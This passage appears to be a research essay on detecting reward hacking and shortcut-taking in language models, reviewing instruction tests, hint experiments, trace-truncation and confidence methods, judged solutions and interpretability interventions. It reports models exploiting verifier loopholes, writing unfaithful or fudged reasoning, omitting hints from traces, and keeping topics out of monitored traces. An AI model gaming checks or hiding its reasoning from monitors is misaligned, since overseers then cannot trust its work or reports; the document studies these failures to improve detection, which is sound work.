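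This arithmetic is sound only if the 60% and 40% are right, and either could be wrong. A model with an explicit strategy might not follow the instruction. Cummins's chess program could contain a rule for moving its queen that nothing outside the program can influence, and a listing strategy could be just as rigid. A model with only habits might follow the instruction almost every time, because developers train models to follow instructions and the new sentence changes the input to every habit at once. The two percentages could then be equal or nearly equal.

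The tester's expected rates of obedience could even be the wrong way round. A model using a strategy to get past the verifier might respond to the instruction with a list that looks like a rule, for example one that names the cars or describes each train in full. Lists of cars would count as disobedience, so the tester might have done better to expect 40% obedience from a strategy and 60% from habits. The same results would then give odds of 20 to 1 against a strategy instead of 20 to 1 in favor. Lists of descriptions would technically obey the instruction, however, and could make a model look as if it had given up the shortcut.

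The right figures would be hard to guess, because similar instructions have had different effects in different studies. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave AI agents machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, and judges classified 57.1% of the final solutions as exploiting them. A prompt telling the agents to avoid methods that wouldn't generalise lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), six of eight models still cheated at least sometimes after a short instruction not to, and a formal policy document reduced cheating further. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), all five models tested cheated less at games when the prompt explicitly forbade it, but cheating didn't stop.

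Whether models obey evidently varies with the task, the model and the wording. We can't get the two percentages from these results, because we don't know whether the models that disobeyed had an explicit strategy. Researchers could measure the percentages by building models whose internals they understand, some with a single state that produces lists and some with many separate habits, and giving both kinds the instruction. The tester would then only have to assume that commercial models resemble the constructed ones.

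### What the shortcut counts imply about internal representation

In their appendix, Helff and colleagues blame small models' lists on a weak internal representation of the task and call larger models' lists a "deliberate fallback". Both claims go well beyond what their test can detect. The explanation for small models also seems to conflict with the abstract, which describes the shortcuts as "not a failure of understanding".

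Helff and colleagues had no access to the internals of the GPT-5 models, so their evidence is the number of shortcuts each model took. GPT-5 nano took 368 and the full GPT-5 took four. Three things could each explain this difference: the smaller model had a weaker grasp of the task, it was trained with more verifiers that accepted lists, or it had a stronger habit of copying statements from the prompt. The researchers don't derive different predictions from these explanations, so the counts give little reason to prefer any of them.

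Some of their other results mostly count against the simplest form of the weak-representation idea. GPT-5 nano wrote no lists on the 250 basic problems, where it nearly always found a genuine rule. If it had lacked a representation of what the task required, it should have listed the trains there at least occasionally, since a list is just as easy to write for a simple problem. A weak encoding of the objective in GPT-5 mini's weights wouldn't by itself explain why that model wrote lists only at medium and high effort. The objective may stop guiding the model's output during long reasoning, but the counts can't confirm that.

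Model size is a poor explanation too. OLMo-3 7B is also small, and it wrote no lists despite failing most of the tasks. Its developer and training were different from GPT-5 nano's, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of size. Even within the GPT-5 family, nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the models differ only in size.

GPT-5 listed the trains in only about 2% of the tasks where it failed to find a genuine rule, compared with about 69% for GPT-5 nano. The description "it lists the trains when it can't find a rule" therefore fits GPT-5 nano fairly well and GPT-5 poorly, the reverse of what the appendix suggests. Even for GPT-5 nano, calling this a fallback only describes the outputs, since trying kinds of answer in a fixed order would produce the same pattern.

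The required format could explain GPT-5's disguised list, though the list may look more deliberate. GPT-5 took only four shortcuts in 1,000 tasks, which is too few for a follow-up. At that rate, finding 37 tasks on which it wrote a list would require running more than 9,000, which would cost about $950 based on the study's figures.

An easier experiment could test the claim about small models. The tester would show GPT-5 nano a problem with two proposed answers, a genuine rule and a list of names, and ask which one follows the instructions. If the model nearly always chose the rule but still wrote lists when it answered on its own, a poor grasp of the objective would be a less likely explanation for the lists. This test also assumes that the model uses the same representation of the task when it judges an answer as when it writes one.

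## What do reasoning traces and other partial signals add?

A reasoning trace can reveal a shortcut that the final answer doesn't show. Suppose the answer to a problem is 42, which is also the problem's number in the dataset. A trace containing "the problem number is probably the answer" would reveal the shortcut. A trace without such a sentence is much weaker evidence that the model solved the problem, because the model may have copied the number and still written ordinary working.

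OpenAI argued in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* that monitoring reasoning traces, or chains of thought, can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) also recommend monitoring traces but warn that it misses some misbehaviour.

The lists of trains would be a good place to try it with GPT-OSS 120B, because anyone can read that model's raw traces. If the model often wrote that it would list the trains, its strategy would be explicit in the sense of being written down, but a tester would still have to show that writing this affected the answer.

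### Does the written working produce the answer?

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small networks to do sums with one written step in the middle, such as

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The arithmetic wraps around at 97, so −1 becomes 96. A network could compute 96 from the middle step, or compute it directly from the original sum and ignore the middle step. It would write the same line either way, so checking the line for consistency wouldn't reveal which it had done.

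A tester can alter the middle step to check whether a network uses it. If the tester replaces 18 with 30, a network that uses the step answers 11, while one that ignores it still answers 96.

Which method the networks learned depended on their training data. In some of the examples, the researchers put a random number in the middle step but left the final answer correct. The networks learned to use the middle step when few examples had this error, but to skip it when the error rate passed a critical level. These networks had only three layers and weren't trained on English, so the critical rate means little for language models. But the reason for the switch is general. If the written steps are unreliable and the final answers are right, a network predicts the answers better by ignoring the steps. RLVR might create a similar pressure when the verifier checks only the answer, though this experiment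 didn't test that.

A tester could do the same with GPT-OSS 120B by deleting the sentence about listing the trains and letting the model continue. If the model still wrote a list, the deleted sentence probably described the decision to write one but didn't cause it.

### Planted hints

The best-known evidence that reasoning traces leave out influences on a model's answer comes from experiments with hints. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) credits a 2023 study by Turpin, Michael and colleagues with introducing the method. They added misleading features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert, or worked examples in which the position of the right option followed a pattern. These features changed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their explanations.

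Chen, Benton and colleagues extended the design in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), whose results Young also reports. They put six types of hint into multiple-choice questions, including appeals to the model's tendency to agree with people, answers given away in metadata, and ways to exploit the grader. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its trace 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Traces that didn't acknowledge the hint were longer on average than those that did, so a long trace can still leave out what changed the answer. In another experiment, models learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

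Young repeated the main experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six types of hint, for 41,832 runs in total. Hints influenced 10,276 of the answers. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did.

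A tester can use these rates to work out how much to infer from a trace that doesn't mention a hint. Suppose the tester starts with even odds (a 50% chance) that the model used the hint, and suppose traces never report using a hint that the model ignored. If traces report the hints that models use with probability a, a trace that doesn't mention the hint multiplies those odds by 1 − a.

| Acknowledgement rate | Where it comes from | Chance that the model used the hint, given a silent trace |
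|---|---|---|
| Under 2% | Models trained to exploit hints | Over 49% |
| 25% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43% |
| 39% | DeepSeek-R1 | 38% |
| 89.9% | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 9% |

If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning trace doesn't mention a hint, that barely lowers the suspicion that the model used it. For the newest DeepSeek model in Young's study, the same omission lowers the suspicion a lot, but only for hints like the ones in the experiment. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Helpful hints are more like shortcuts, because using them gets the model credit.

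The rates also depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Three classifiers applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and for one type of hint, two of them agreed barely more often than chance. Some apparent omissions may also be cases where the model changed its answer at random, so there was no influence from the hint to acknowledge.

A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of Young's traces but only about 28.6% of the answers shown to the user. Young goes too far in inferring that the models recognise the influence internally and "systematically suppress" it in their outputs. Answers are usually shorter than traces and omit most of their content, and a trace can contain a keyword because the model considered the hint and dismissed it. The gap still matters to an outside tester, who often can't read the trace.

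In all of these experiments, the researchers detected the hint's influence by comparing answers with and without it, which is an ordinary invariance test. They used the trace only to check whether it mentioned that influence. Without a planted hint, a tester doesn't know which omission to look for in the trace.

### Cutting the trace short

A model that takes a shortcut may have its answer long before its reasoning trace ends. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) uses this to look for shortcuts that the trace doesn't mention, with a method called TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation).

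The tester takes a finished trace, keeps only the first part of it, adds the marker that ends the model's reasoning, and so forces the model to answer. The tester repeats this with longer and longer parts. On mathematics problems, the researchers sampled five answers at each cut and recorded what share of them earned the reward. The TRACE score is the area under the resulting curve:

score = ∫₀¹ R(q) dq

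Here q is the share of the trace that the model may use, and R(q) is the average reward when it answers at that point. In the invented example below, both models end with a rewarded answer. The scores come from joining the points with straight lines.

| Share of the trace kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that needs its working | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.275 |
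| Model that copies the answer from the prompt | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |

The researchers use the model's average score before reinforcement learning as the threshold for suspicious scores, assuming that the model took no shortcuts at that stage.

They tested the method by training small Qwen and Llama models on tasks with planted loopholes:

| Task | Loophole in the prompt | Loophole in the verifier |
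|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The correct answer appears as the problem's ID | Any negative number passes |
| Code | The prompt includes a solution | Any program containing the word "else" passes |

The coding prompt also told the model not to cheat, and to admit it if it used the solution.

The researchers then checked which responses were really shortcuts. For the loopholes in the prompt, they replaced the correct hint with a wrong one, asked the model again and checked whether it failed. This is stricter than removing the hint, because a model that can solve the problem but copies the hint when given one would still pass once the hint was gone. For the loopholes in the verifier, they rechecked the same response with a verifier that had no loophole, as Helff and colleagues did with their renamed trains.

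Shortcut reasoning can be hard to spot in a trace. In one case, the problem asked for the number of ways to arrange seven books on a shelf under certain conditions, and the prompt contained the answer, 48, disguised as an ID. The model wrote a plausible argument that ended "2! * 2! * 3! * 4 = 48". That product is 96, so the model had fudged the arithmetic to match the number in the prompt. In another case, a model trained with the faulty verifier did its working normally and then put a minus sign in front of the answer. Forcing it to answer early exposed this, because its early answers were negative too.

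Wang, Joshi and colleagues compared TRACE with a monitor, a second language model that read each full trace and judged whether it showed a shortcut. They report F1, which combines the share of flagged responses that are shortcuts with the share of shortcuts that the method flags, and is 1 for a perfect method. In a test with loopholes in the prompt, TRACE came close to 1 on mathematics, while the monitor levelled off near 0.7. On code, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1. The monitors were Qwen2.5 models with 72 and 32 billion weights, which are weak by the standards of December 2026. A current model would very likely notice that the product is not 48, but it would have no arithmetic error to find if the copied answer came with correct working.

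The monitor did better when the shortcut took some effort. When the researchers disguised the hint as a small calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12, the models tended to work it out in the trace, where the larger monitor could detect it. Reading the trace is therefore a good way to detect shortcuts that take effort, but for quick ones it is better to cut the trace short.

TRACE looks for shortcuts that are called "implicit" because the reasoning trace looks harmless. They are implicit only in that the trace doesn't state them, and an internal state might still encode the shortcut and cause the answer. A high score shows that the model didn't need most of its written reasoning to get the reward, but not what it used instead.

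### Is the shortcut easier than the solution?

TRACE relies on the shortcut being easier than solving the problem. That is plainly true when the answer is in the prompt, but it may not be for the lists of trains. GPT-5 mini wrote no lists at low effort and many at high effort, so it may fall back on a list after a long, unsuccessful search. If it had no list ready until the last tenth of its trace, its TRACE score would be low, and it would look like a model that needed its reasoning to solve the problem.

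The method could also make the opposite mistake. A model that would have found a genuine rule, given time, may write a list because the tester interrupts it and requires an answer. A verifier that checks only the labels would reward the list, giving the model a high score. Isomorphic verification would prevent this, but a model that does rely on lists would then score close to zero, because its lists would never be rewarded.

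A model can also score high without taking a shortcut. If a problem is easy enough to answer without reasoning, the curve rises at once, and Wang, Joshi and colleagues noticed that models relied less on their traces when trained on multiple-choice questions and logic puzzles. Some models also keep writing long after they have found the answer. The researchers suggest measuring how much this inflates the score on a set of questions without loopholes, but they leave that to later work. They also expect that penalising high scores during training would teach the model to take shortcuts that show up only at the end of the trace.

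TRACE needs more than black-box access, although it doesn't need activations. The tester must see the raw trace, restart the model from a shortened version of it, and run a verifier with the loophole the model exploits. To set the threshold, the tester also needs the model from before reinforcement learning. Outsiders therefore can't run the test on the main commercial models, which don't expose their raw traces.

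### Early confidence in the answer

*When Confidence Rises Too Early* describes a similar method, from September 2026, that needs no verifier. It too ends the trace early, but instead of sampling answers and marking them, it measures how sure the model is about the next token, the first of its answer. If the model gives token i a probability of pᵢ, its confidence is the negative of the entropy:

C = Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

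A model that gives one token a probability of 97% and three others 1% each has a confidence of about −0.17. One that splits its probability equally among four tokens has a confidence of about −1.39. The tester calculates the model's confidence after each step of the trace and takes the area under that curve. A large area means the model settled on its answer early.

The researchers compared this with TRACE and with GPT-4o as a monitor. Their settings included an explicit hint ("A Stanford professor thinks the answer is..."), an answer hidden in the prompt, and a faulty verifier that accepted, for instance, any multiple of 5. These are the F1 scores for one of the three models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct:

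| Task | Source of the shortcut | Monitor | TRACE | Early confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Professor's hint | 0.641 | 0.658 | 0.732 |
| Mathematics | Hidden answer | 0.622 | 0.902 | 0.904 |
| Mathematics | Faulty verifier | 0.602 | 0.908 | 0.906 |
| Code | Professor's hint | 0.627 | 0.626 | 0.633 |
| Code | Hidden answer | 0.384 | 0.658 | 0.748 |
| Code | Faulty verifier | 0.522 | 0.738 | 0.796 |

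Early confidence roughly matched TRACE on mathematics and beat it on code, and it ran about 15 times faster because it needs no repeated sampling. But both methods did well mainly on models that the researchers had trained to exploit one particular loophole, and they did worse with the professor's hint, where the model had no such training. The results for that hint on code may be worthless, because a tester could score 0.67 by flagging every response if half of them were shortcuts.

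The labels also differ from those in the TRACE study. Here a response counts as a shortcut if the model gets the answer wrong without the hint. A model that could solve the problem but copied the answer anyway would therefore count as reasoning faithfully, so some of the false alarms may be real shortcuts.

Asking models for their confidence worked badly. When the researchers asked whether an answer would pass the verifier, models usually reported less confidence in answers reached by a shortcut. The researchers call this sandbagging, where a model deliberately understates what it can do. A simpler explanation is that a model has good reason to doubt an answer it hasn't worked out.

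The method would need changes to work on the train problems. A genuine rule starts with "eastbound(Train)" and a list with "eastbound(train0)", so the first token is the same in both. The model could give that token a probability near 1 from the start, whichever it was going to write.

### Judging the written solution

Most testers have no raw trace to cut short, but they can ask a model to explain its answer. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, using problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They checked the explanations for "solution hacking", where a model gets the right answer but replaces an essential step with guessing, searching or recall, and so never shows that the answer follows.

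In one problem, the task is to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. The model recalled thallium sulphate, checked that it fitted and stopped, without calculating the percentages for two obvious alternatives, thallium carbonate (87%) and thallium nitrate (77%). Another response solved a similar problem legitimately. It also tested a candidate, iron, but it had first derived an equation from the data, and it used that equation to rule out the alternatives.

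The researchers' main mathematical example is less convincing. The task was to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and searched nearby numbers until it found the primes. Ren and colleagues call this a hack because the model skipped the intended number theory. But every whole number has only one prime factorisation, so finding six primes with the right product proves that they are the answer. By the researchers' own criteria, such a conclusive check can be legitimate, and many mathematicians would call the search sensible.

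Ren and colleagues used a panel of three language models to measure how common such solutions are. The judges received the problem and the written solution, but not the correct answer, and no model judged its own work. The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to common problems, 28.3% of solutions to Olympiad-level problems and 37.4% of solutions to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions.

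These percentages exaggerate how often a shortcut earned credit because, despite the definition, they include flagged solutions with wrong final answers. GPT-4.1, for example, had 60.4% of its solutions flagged but got only 10.1% of the answers right. Among correct answers on the two harder levels, the judges flagged between 8.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 44.1% (GPT-4.1). The inclusion of weaker models on the harder levels also affects the trend. With only the strongest version from each family, the rates on those levels fall to 16.1% and 26.3%, still a steep rise from 2.2%.

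To check the judges, Ren and colleagues had experts with doctorates label 300 of the solutions, one expert per solution. The experts found shortcuts in 35.2%. The panel of judges caught 61.2% of these shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the solutions the experts considered clean. It caught 76% of the shortcuts in mathematics but only 44% in chemistry, where a judge often has to redo the calculation to notice that the model skipped it. The researchers conclude that their shortcut rates are lower bounds. A separate correction, based on the expert labels and an earlier version of the judge, supports this for the three strongest of the original models, because it raises those models' estimated rates in all three subjects.

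### Does a solution record how the model found the answer?

Some of the judges' mistakes happened because they believed what the model had written. In one solution, the model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime, and the judge accepted the claim. An expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1867.

A solution can be free of false claims and still not describe how the model got the answer. A model could guess the answer in its hidden reasoning, then work backwards to a valid derivation and present only that. The judges would rightly find nothing wrong with it. Another model might derive the answer carefully in its hidden reasoning and then give a brief explanation that reads like a guess. Published mathematical proofs also seldom mention the examples or hunches that led to them.

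A valid derivation is enough if the tester only wants to know whether the model can justify its answer, wherever the derivation came from. But it is only indirect evidence of what produced the answer, and a polished derivation may mislead. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* found that reward models, which score responses by how good they seem, tended to accept shortcut responses because the working looked plausible.

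Ren and colleagues also told three of the models not to use shortcuts and allowed them to say that they could not solve a problem rigorously. With the strictest instruction, the share of flagged solutions fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of answers that were both correct and free of flagged shortcuts fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%, so most of the drop in accuracy came from losing correct answers that relied on flagged shortcuts.

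The instruction may also have shown the models what a solution should look like, since the researchers based it on the same expert labels as the judges. This could explain some of the drop in flagged solutions, but it can't explain the drop in accuracy or why the models declined to solve 22.5% of the problems. On Olympiad-level mathematics, a milder instruction raised the share of correct and unflagged answers from 51.9% to 56.2%, so the models could sometimes give a derivation that they had otherwise left out.

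### Models that write down less of their reasoning

Traces are most informative when a model can't solve the problem without writing out its working, and newer models can do more without it. In December 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on pre-release tests of frontier models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let a monitor catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

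The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported some of the institute's figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving a specified topic out of their traces when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute gave no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use, so the result doesn't show that they are hiding shortcuts now.

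OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better reasoning without a trace to some changes in architecture and to lower perplexity after the first stage of training, which means that the model predicts text more accurately. Developers aim for lower perplexity, so models will probably keep getting better at reasoning without a trace. The researchers call their measures imperfect proxies for how easily people can monitor a model, but they expect traces to become less useful as models improve. According to Mills's *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI has also acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, and says that this was not intentional.

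A model that solves a problem without visible working isn't necessarily taking a shortcut, since it may carry out all of the intended reasoning internally, as a pupil might do a sum in their head. But a tester can't distinguish this from copying or guessing by reading the trace, because the trace may be short or missing in all three cases.

The methods that cut the trace short have the same problem. Once a model can solve a problem honestly without written reasoning, its curve rises as early as it would if the model copied the answer, and the score is close to 1 in both cases. Wang, Joshi and colleagues tested models with at most 14 billion parameters, most of which needed written reasoning to solve the study's problems. To use TRACE on a stronger model, a tester should first remove the suspected loophole and make the model answer similar problems without reasoning first. If it often gets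 them right, an early answer is not evidence of a shortcut, and the tester needs harder problems.

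## What does access to a model's internals add?

A researcher with white-box access can look for intermediate steps in a model's activations, alter one, and check whether the answer changes as predicted, which is impossible with prompts alone.

### Changing an intermediate step

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. They gave it the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised the answer from similar sentences in its training data.

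The researchers trained a more readable network to imitate part of the model. This network describes the model's activations in terms of 30 million features, many of which match recognisable concepts, such as Texas. By tracing how the features affected one another, the researchers found a route from Dallas to Texas to Austin. They had found this route in the imitation, so they tested it in the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found using a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

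The swap is stronger evidence than suppressing the Texas features alone would have been, because it produced the specific wrong answer expected if the model reasons in two steps. With suppression alone, a wrong answer could have come from general damage to the model. The swap also resembles Davies's test of revision, since changing what one state encoded changed the behaviour to match.

The model also had direct connections from Dallas to Austin that skipped Texas, so it used two-step reasoning and a shortcut at the same time. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes for almost every prompt they studied, so it may be better to ask how much a shortcut contributed to an answer than whether the model took one.

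Tracing what influenced an answer, without altering anything in the model, can suggest an explanation but doesn't test it. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) traces a model's wrong answer on a maths problem mainly to the marker at the start of the text. The reasoning steps in the prompt had very little influence. The researchers conclude that the model had a built-in leaning towards the wrong answer, rather than that it had misread those steps. Suppressing the marker's influence and checking whether the answer changed would test this.

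### Processes that the outputs left open

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other works out from the 6 and the 9 that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This explanation was plausible, but it did not describe what the model had done. Most people would call the two routes a legitimate alternative method, because both use the numbers in the question.

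The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in texts unrelated to arithmetic. For example, the model used it to predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995. That is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, so the calculation involves adding a 6 and a 9. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction became 1998. Outputs alone could not have shown that one internal state helps with both tasks.

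In another case, Lindsey and colleagues found that when the user suggested an answer to a maths problem, the model worked backwards from it to invent a value for an earlier step. If the last step multiplies by 5 and the user suggests 4, for example, the model gives 0.8 for the step before, whatever the correct value is. An invariance test could detect that the suggestion affected the answer, but not that the model had worked backwards. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary of the research, reports that when the same problem came without a suggestion, the model's written reasoning described using a calculator, while its internals indicated a guess.

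The influence of a hint can be hard to locate even with internal access. In *Thought Branches* (2025), researchers took sentences from traces that a hint had influenced and added them to prompts without the hint. The longer the added passage, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. Models also wrote "Wait", which often signals second thoughts, 30% less often when they had a hint. If a shortcut works through many small effects like these, altering the activations at one point may change little.

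The most useful case for separating an explicit strategy from an implicit pattern is a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to please reward models. It had read documents about these programs' supposed biases, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate. Its training rewarded it for exploiting some of the biases but not others, and it exploited both kinds. Lindsey and colleagues found features that represent the biases and suppressed them:

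| Behaviour | Directly trained? | Normal rate | Rate with the features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem it has just written | No | 48% | 12% |
| Advising the user to call 9-1-1 after listing law schools | No | 42% | 6% |
| Advising the user to vote after listing law schools | Yes | 56% | 0% |

A shared set of features therefore helped to cause several different behaviours, including some that the developers had never trained. This is good evidence of an explicit strategy in the causal sense. When a user asked for the best ingredient in a soup, however, the model answered "Chocolate" mostly because of direct connections from ordinary cooking features. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so the model had both a general strategy and a narrow habit that favoured chocolate. A model that lists trains could also have both.

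These results are selected successes with an old model. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they note that even their best cases explain only a small part of what the model does.

### Predicting sensitivity to irrelevant details

In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) asked whether a model's activations reveal that an irrelevant detail will affect it. One of their problems is to calculate an object's kinetic energy from its mass and speed, with the floor area of the laboratory included as an irrelevant detail. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the correct answer, 36 joules, for all four floor areas they tried. But the probability it assigned to that answer fell by almost two thirds between the smallest area and the largest. An invariance test that compared only the answers would not have detected this drop.

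The researchers wrote 155 such problems in four versions each and used algebra software to prove that the changes didn't affect the answer. They called a model sensitive to a problem if the probability of the correct answer fell by a factor of at least 1.65 in any altered version. Of the 140 problems in the main test, Qwen was sensitive to 70 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 32, but only 25 problems affected both. The largest effects came from irrelevant numbers close to the answer. In one problem with a correct answer of 6.928, an irrelevant torque of 6.9 cut the probability of the correct answer by a factor of more than 20,000.

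Mishra and colleagues then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations before the model answers, and compared it with predictors that need less access. They scored each predictor by the chance that it ranks a random sensitive problem above a random stable one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Predictor | What it uses | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations | 0.760 |
| Uncertainty about the next token | Token probabilities | 0.727 |
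| Comparison of two versions | Outputs | 0.668 |
| Words in the problem | The prompt | 0.651 |
| Written reasoning | The reasoning trace | 0.599 |

The probe's lead over the uncertainty measure could easily be chance, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.074 to 0.141. Another probe, trained only to predict whether the model would answer correctly, scored 0.766. Much of what the first probe detects may therefore be difficulty, though it still scored 0.738 after the researchers removed the part that difficulty explained. The study doesn't show that the probe works in areas of physics it wasn't trained on. Token probabilities may be nearly as good as full internal access for flagging risky questions.

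Internal access helped more when the researchers altered the model. They disabled four attention heads in one layer and retested 20 problems on which Qwen had been strongly sensitive. On their scale, 0 means the change had no effect and 1 means it removed the drop in probability. Disabling the heads scored 1.87, with a single head accounting for nearly all the effect. Random changes of the same size scored 0.02. Accuracy on other problems hardly changed.

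A score of 1.87 means that the change overshot, although Mishra and colleagues say that it cancels the sensitivity. On average, the model became more confident in the altered versions than in the original, so the irrelevant detail still affected it, but in the opposite direction. The experiment shows that the head plays a causal part, but not that the model now ignores the detail. The same procedure had no reliable effect in Llama or in a DeepSeek model.

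The study also shows that a signal that predicts sensitivity well may not cause it. Even when the researchers pushed Qwen's activations strongly in the direction the probe had learned, only 37% of the stable problems became sensitive.

### Testing for a "list the names" strategy

Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment on the lists of trains, but GPT-OSS 120B would be a suitable model for one.

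The researcher would first run each problem many times and keep those on which the model sometimes writes a list and sometimes doesn't. Lists are more common on hard problems, so if the researcher compared runs of different problems, a state that seemed to encode listing might only encode difficulty. The candidate state would be the average difference in activations, just before the answer, between runs with a list and runs without one. If the trace already contains a sentence such as "I'll just list the trains", the activations may only reflect that text, so the researcher should also look at earlier points and at traces that never mention listing.

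Next, the researcher would remove the candidate state on new problems, including kinds not used to find it. If the state encodes a listing strategy, the lists should become much rarer. Adding the state to easy problems should make the model write lists where it would normally find a rule.

Several other checks are needed to work out what the state encodes. The random change and the check for damage follow Mishra and colleagues.

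| Check | Result if the state encodes the shortcut strategy | What a different result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Make a random change of the same size | Lists continue | Any large disturbance stops lists |
| Replace the state with one from a run that found no rule but wrote no list | Lists stop | The state encodes only that the search has failed |
| Remove the state on problems the model normally solves | It still solves them | The change damages its reasoning |
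| Remove the state and ask for the names of the eastbound trains | It still gives them | The state encodes listing of any kind |
| Copy the state from a train problem into the problem about toxic plants | The model lists the toxic plants | The state is tied to trains or to particular names |

The last check corresponds to swapping Texas for California. If the state encodes a general strategy, the model should use the plants' names from the new problem, but if it stores particular names, the model might write "train0" instead.

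If removing one state stopped the lists on many kinds of problem and the other checks came out as predicted, that would be strong evidence of an explicit strategy. If each kind of problem needed its own change, separate habits would be more likely. A partial reduction could mean a mixture of the two. If no change worked, the researcher might have looked in the wrong place, and ruling out every possible state takes far more work than confirming one. Any result would apply to GPT-OSS 120B and might not carry over to GPT-5 nano.

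### One network, many explanations

Even a successful intervention may fit more than one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a tiny network that computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

There are many ways to build XOR from simpler steps. One method checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then outputs 1 if the first check succeeds and the second fails. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then outputs 1 if either check succeeds.

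| Inputs | At least one | Both | Only the first | Only the second | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two methods produce identical outputs through different intermediate steps. Only the first treats the inputs 0, 0 and 1, 1 differently along the way, so someone who could look inside the network might expect to find out which method it uses.

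The network had two hidden layers of three units each, so Méloux and colleagues could try every possibility. They removed parts of the network and found 85 sub-networks that still computed XOR perfectly. They could read the units in each sub-network as logical steps in about 536 ways on average, which gives roughly 45,500 explanations.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate methods and searching for groups of units that behaved like each method's intermediate steps. They altered those units and checked whether the output changed as it would under that method. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each method.

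The 85 sub-networks are less surprising than they sound, since several parts of a network can each do the same job on their own. The 159 matches are more troubling because they come from interventions, which are supposed to distinguish between explanations that fit the outputs equally well. Some of the matches might be true together if the network runs several methods in parallel, but Méloux and colleagues treat them as rivals because each is a different account of how the network computes XOR.

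Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number from the first approach rose from 38 to 910,000. Training on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, though the effect levelled off after four tasks. Language models learn far more tasks than that, so they may have fewer rival explanations, but nobody can count the explanations in a network that large.

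Méloux and colleagues suggest that predicting or controlling behaviour may not require a single explanation. A developer who finds that removing a state stops the lists can use that result without knowing exactly what the state encodes. Claiming that the state encodes "list the names when no rule turns up" is riskier. To support that claim, a researcher should look for rival descriptions and find an intervention for which they imply different results, such as copying the state into the plant problem.

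### Reading activations without a complete explanation

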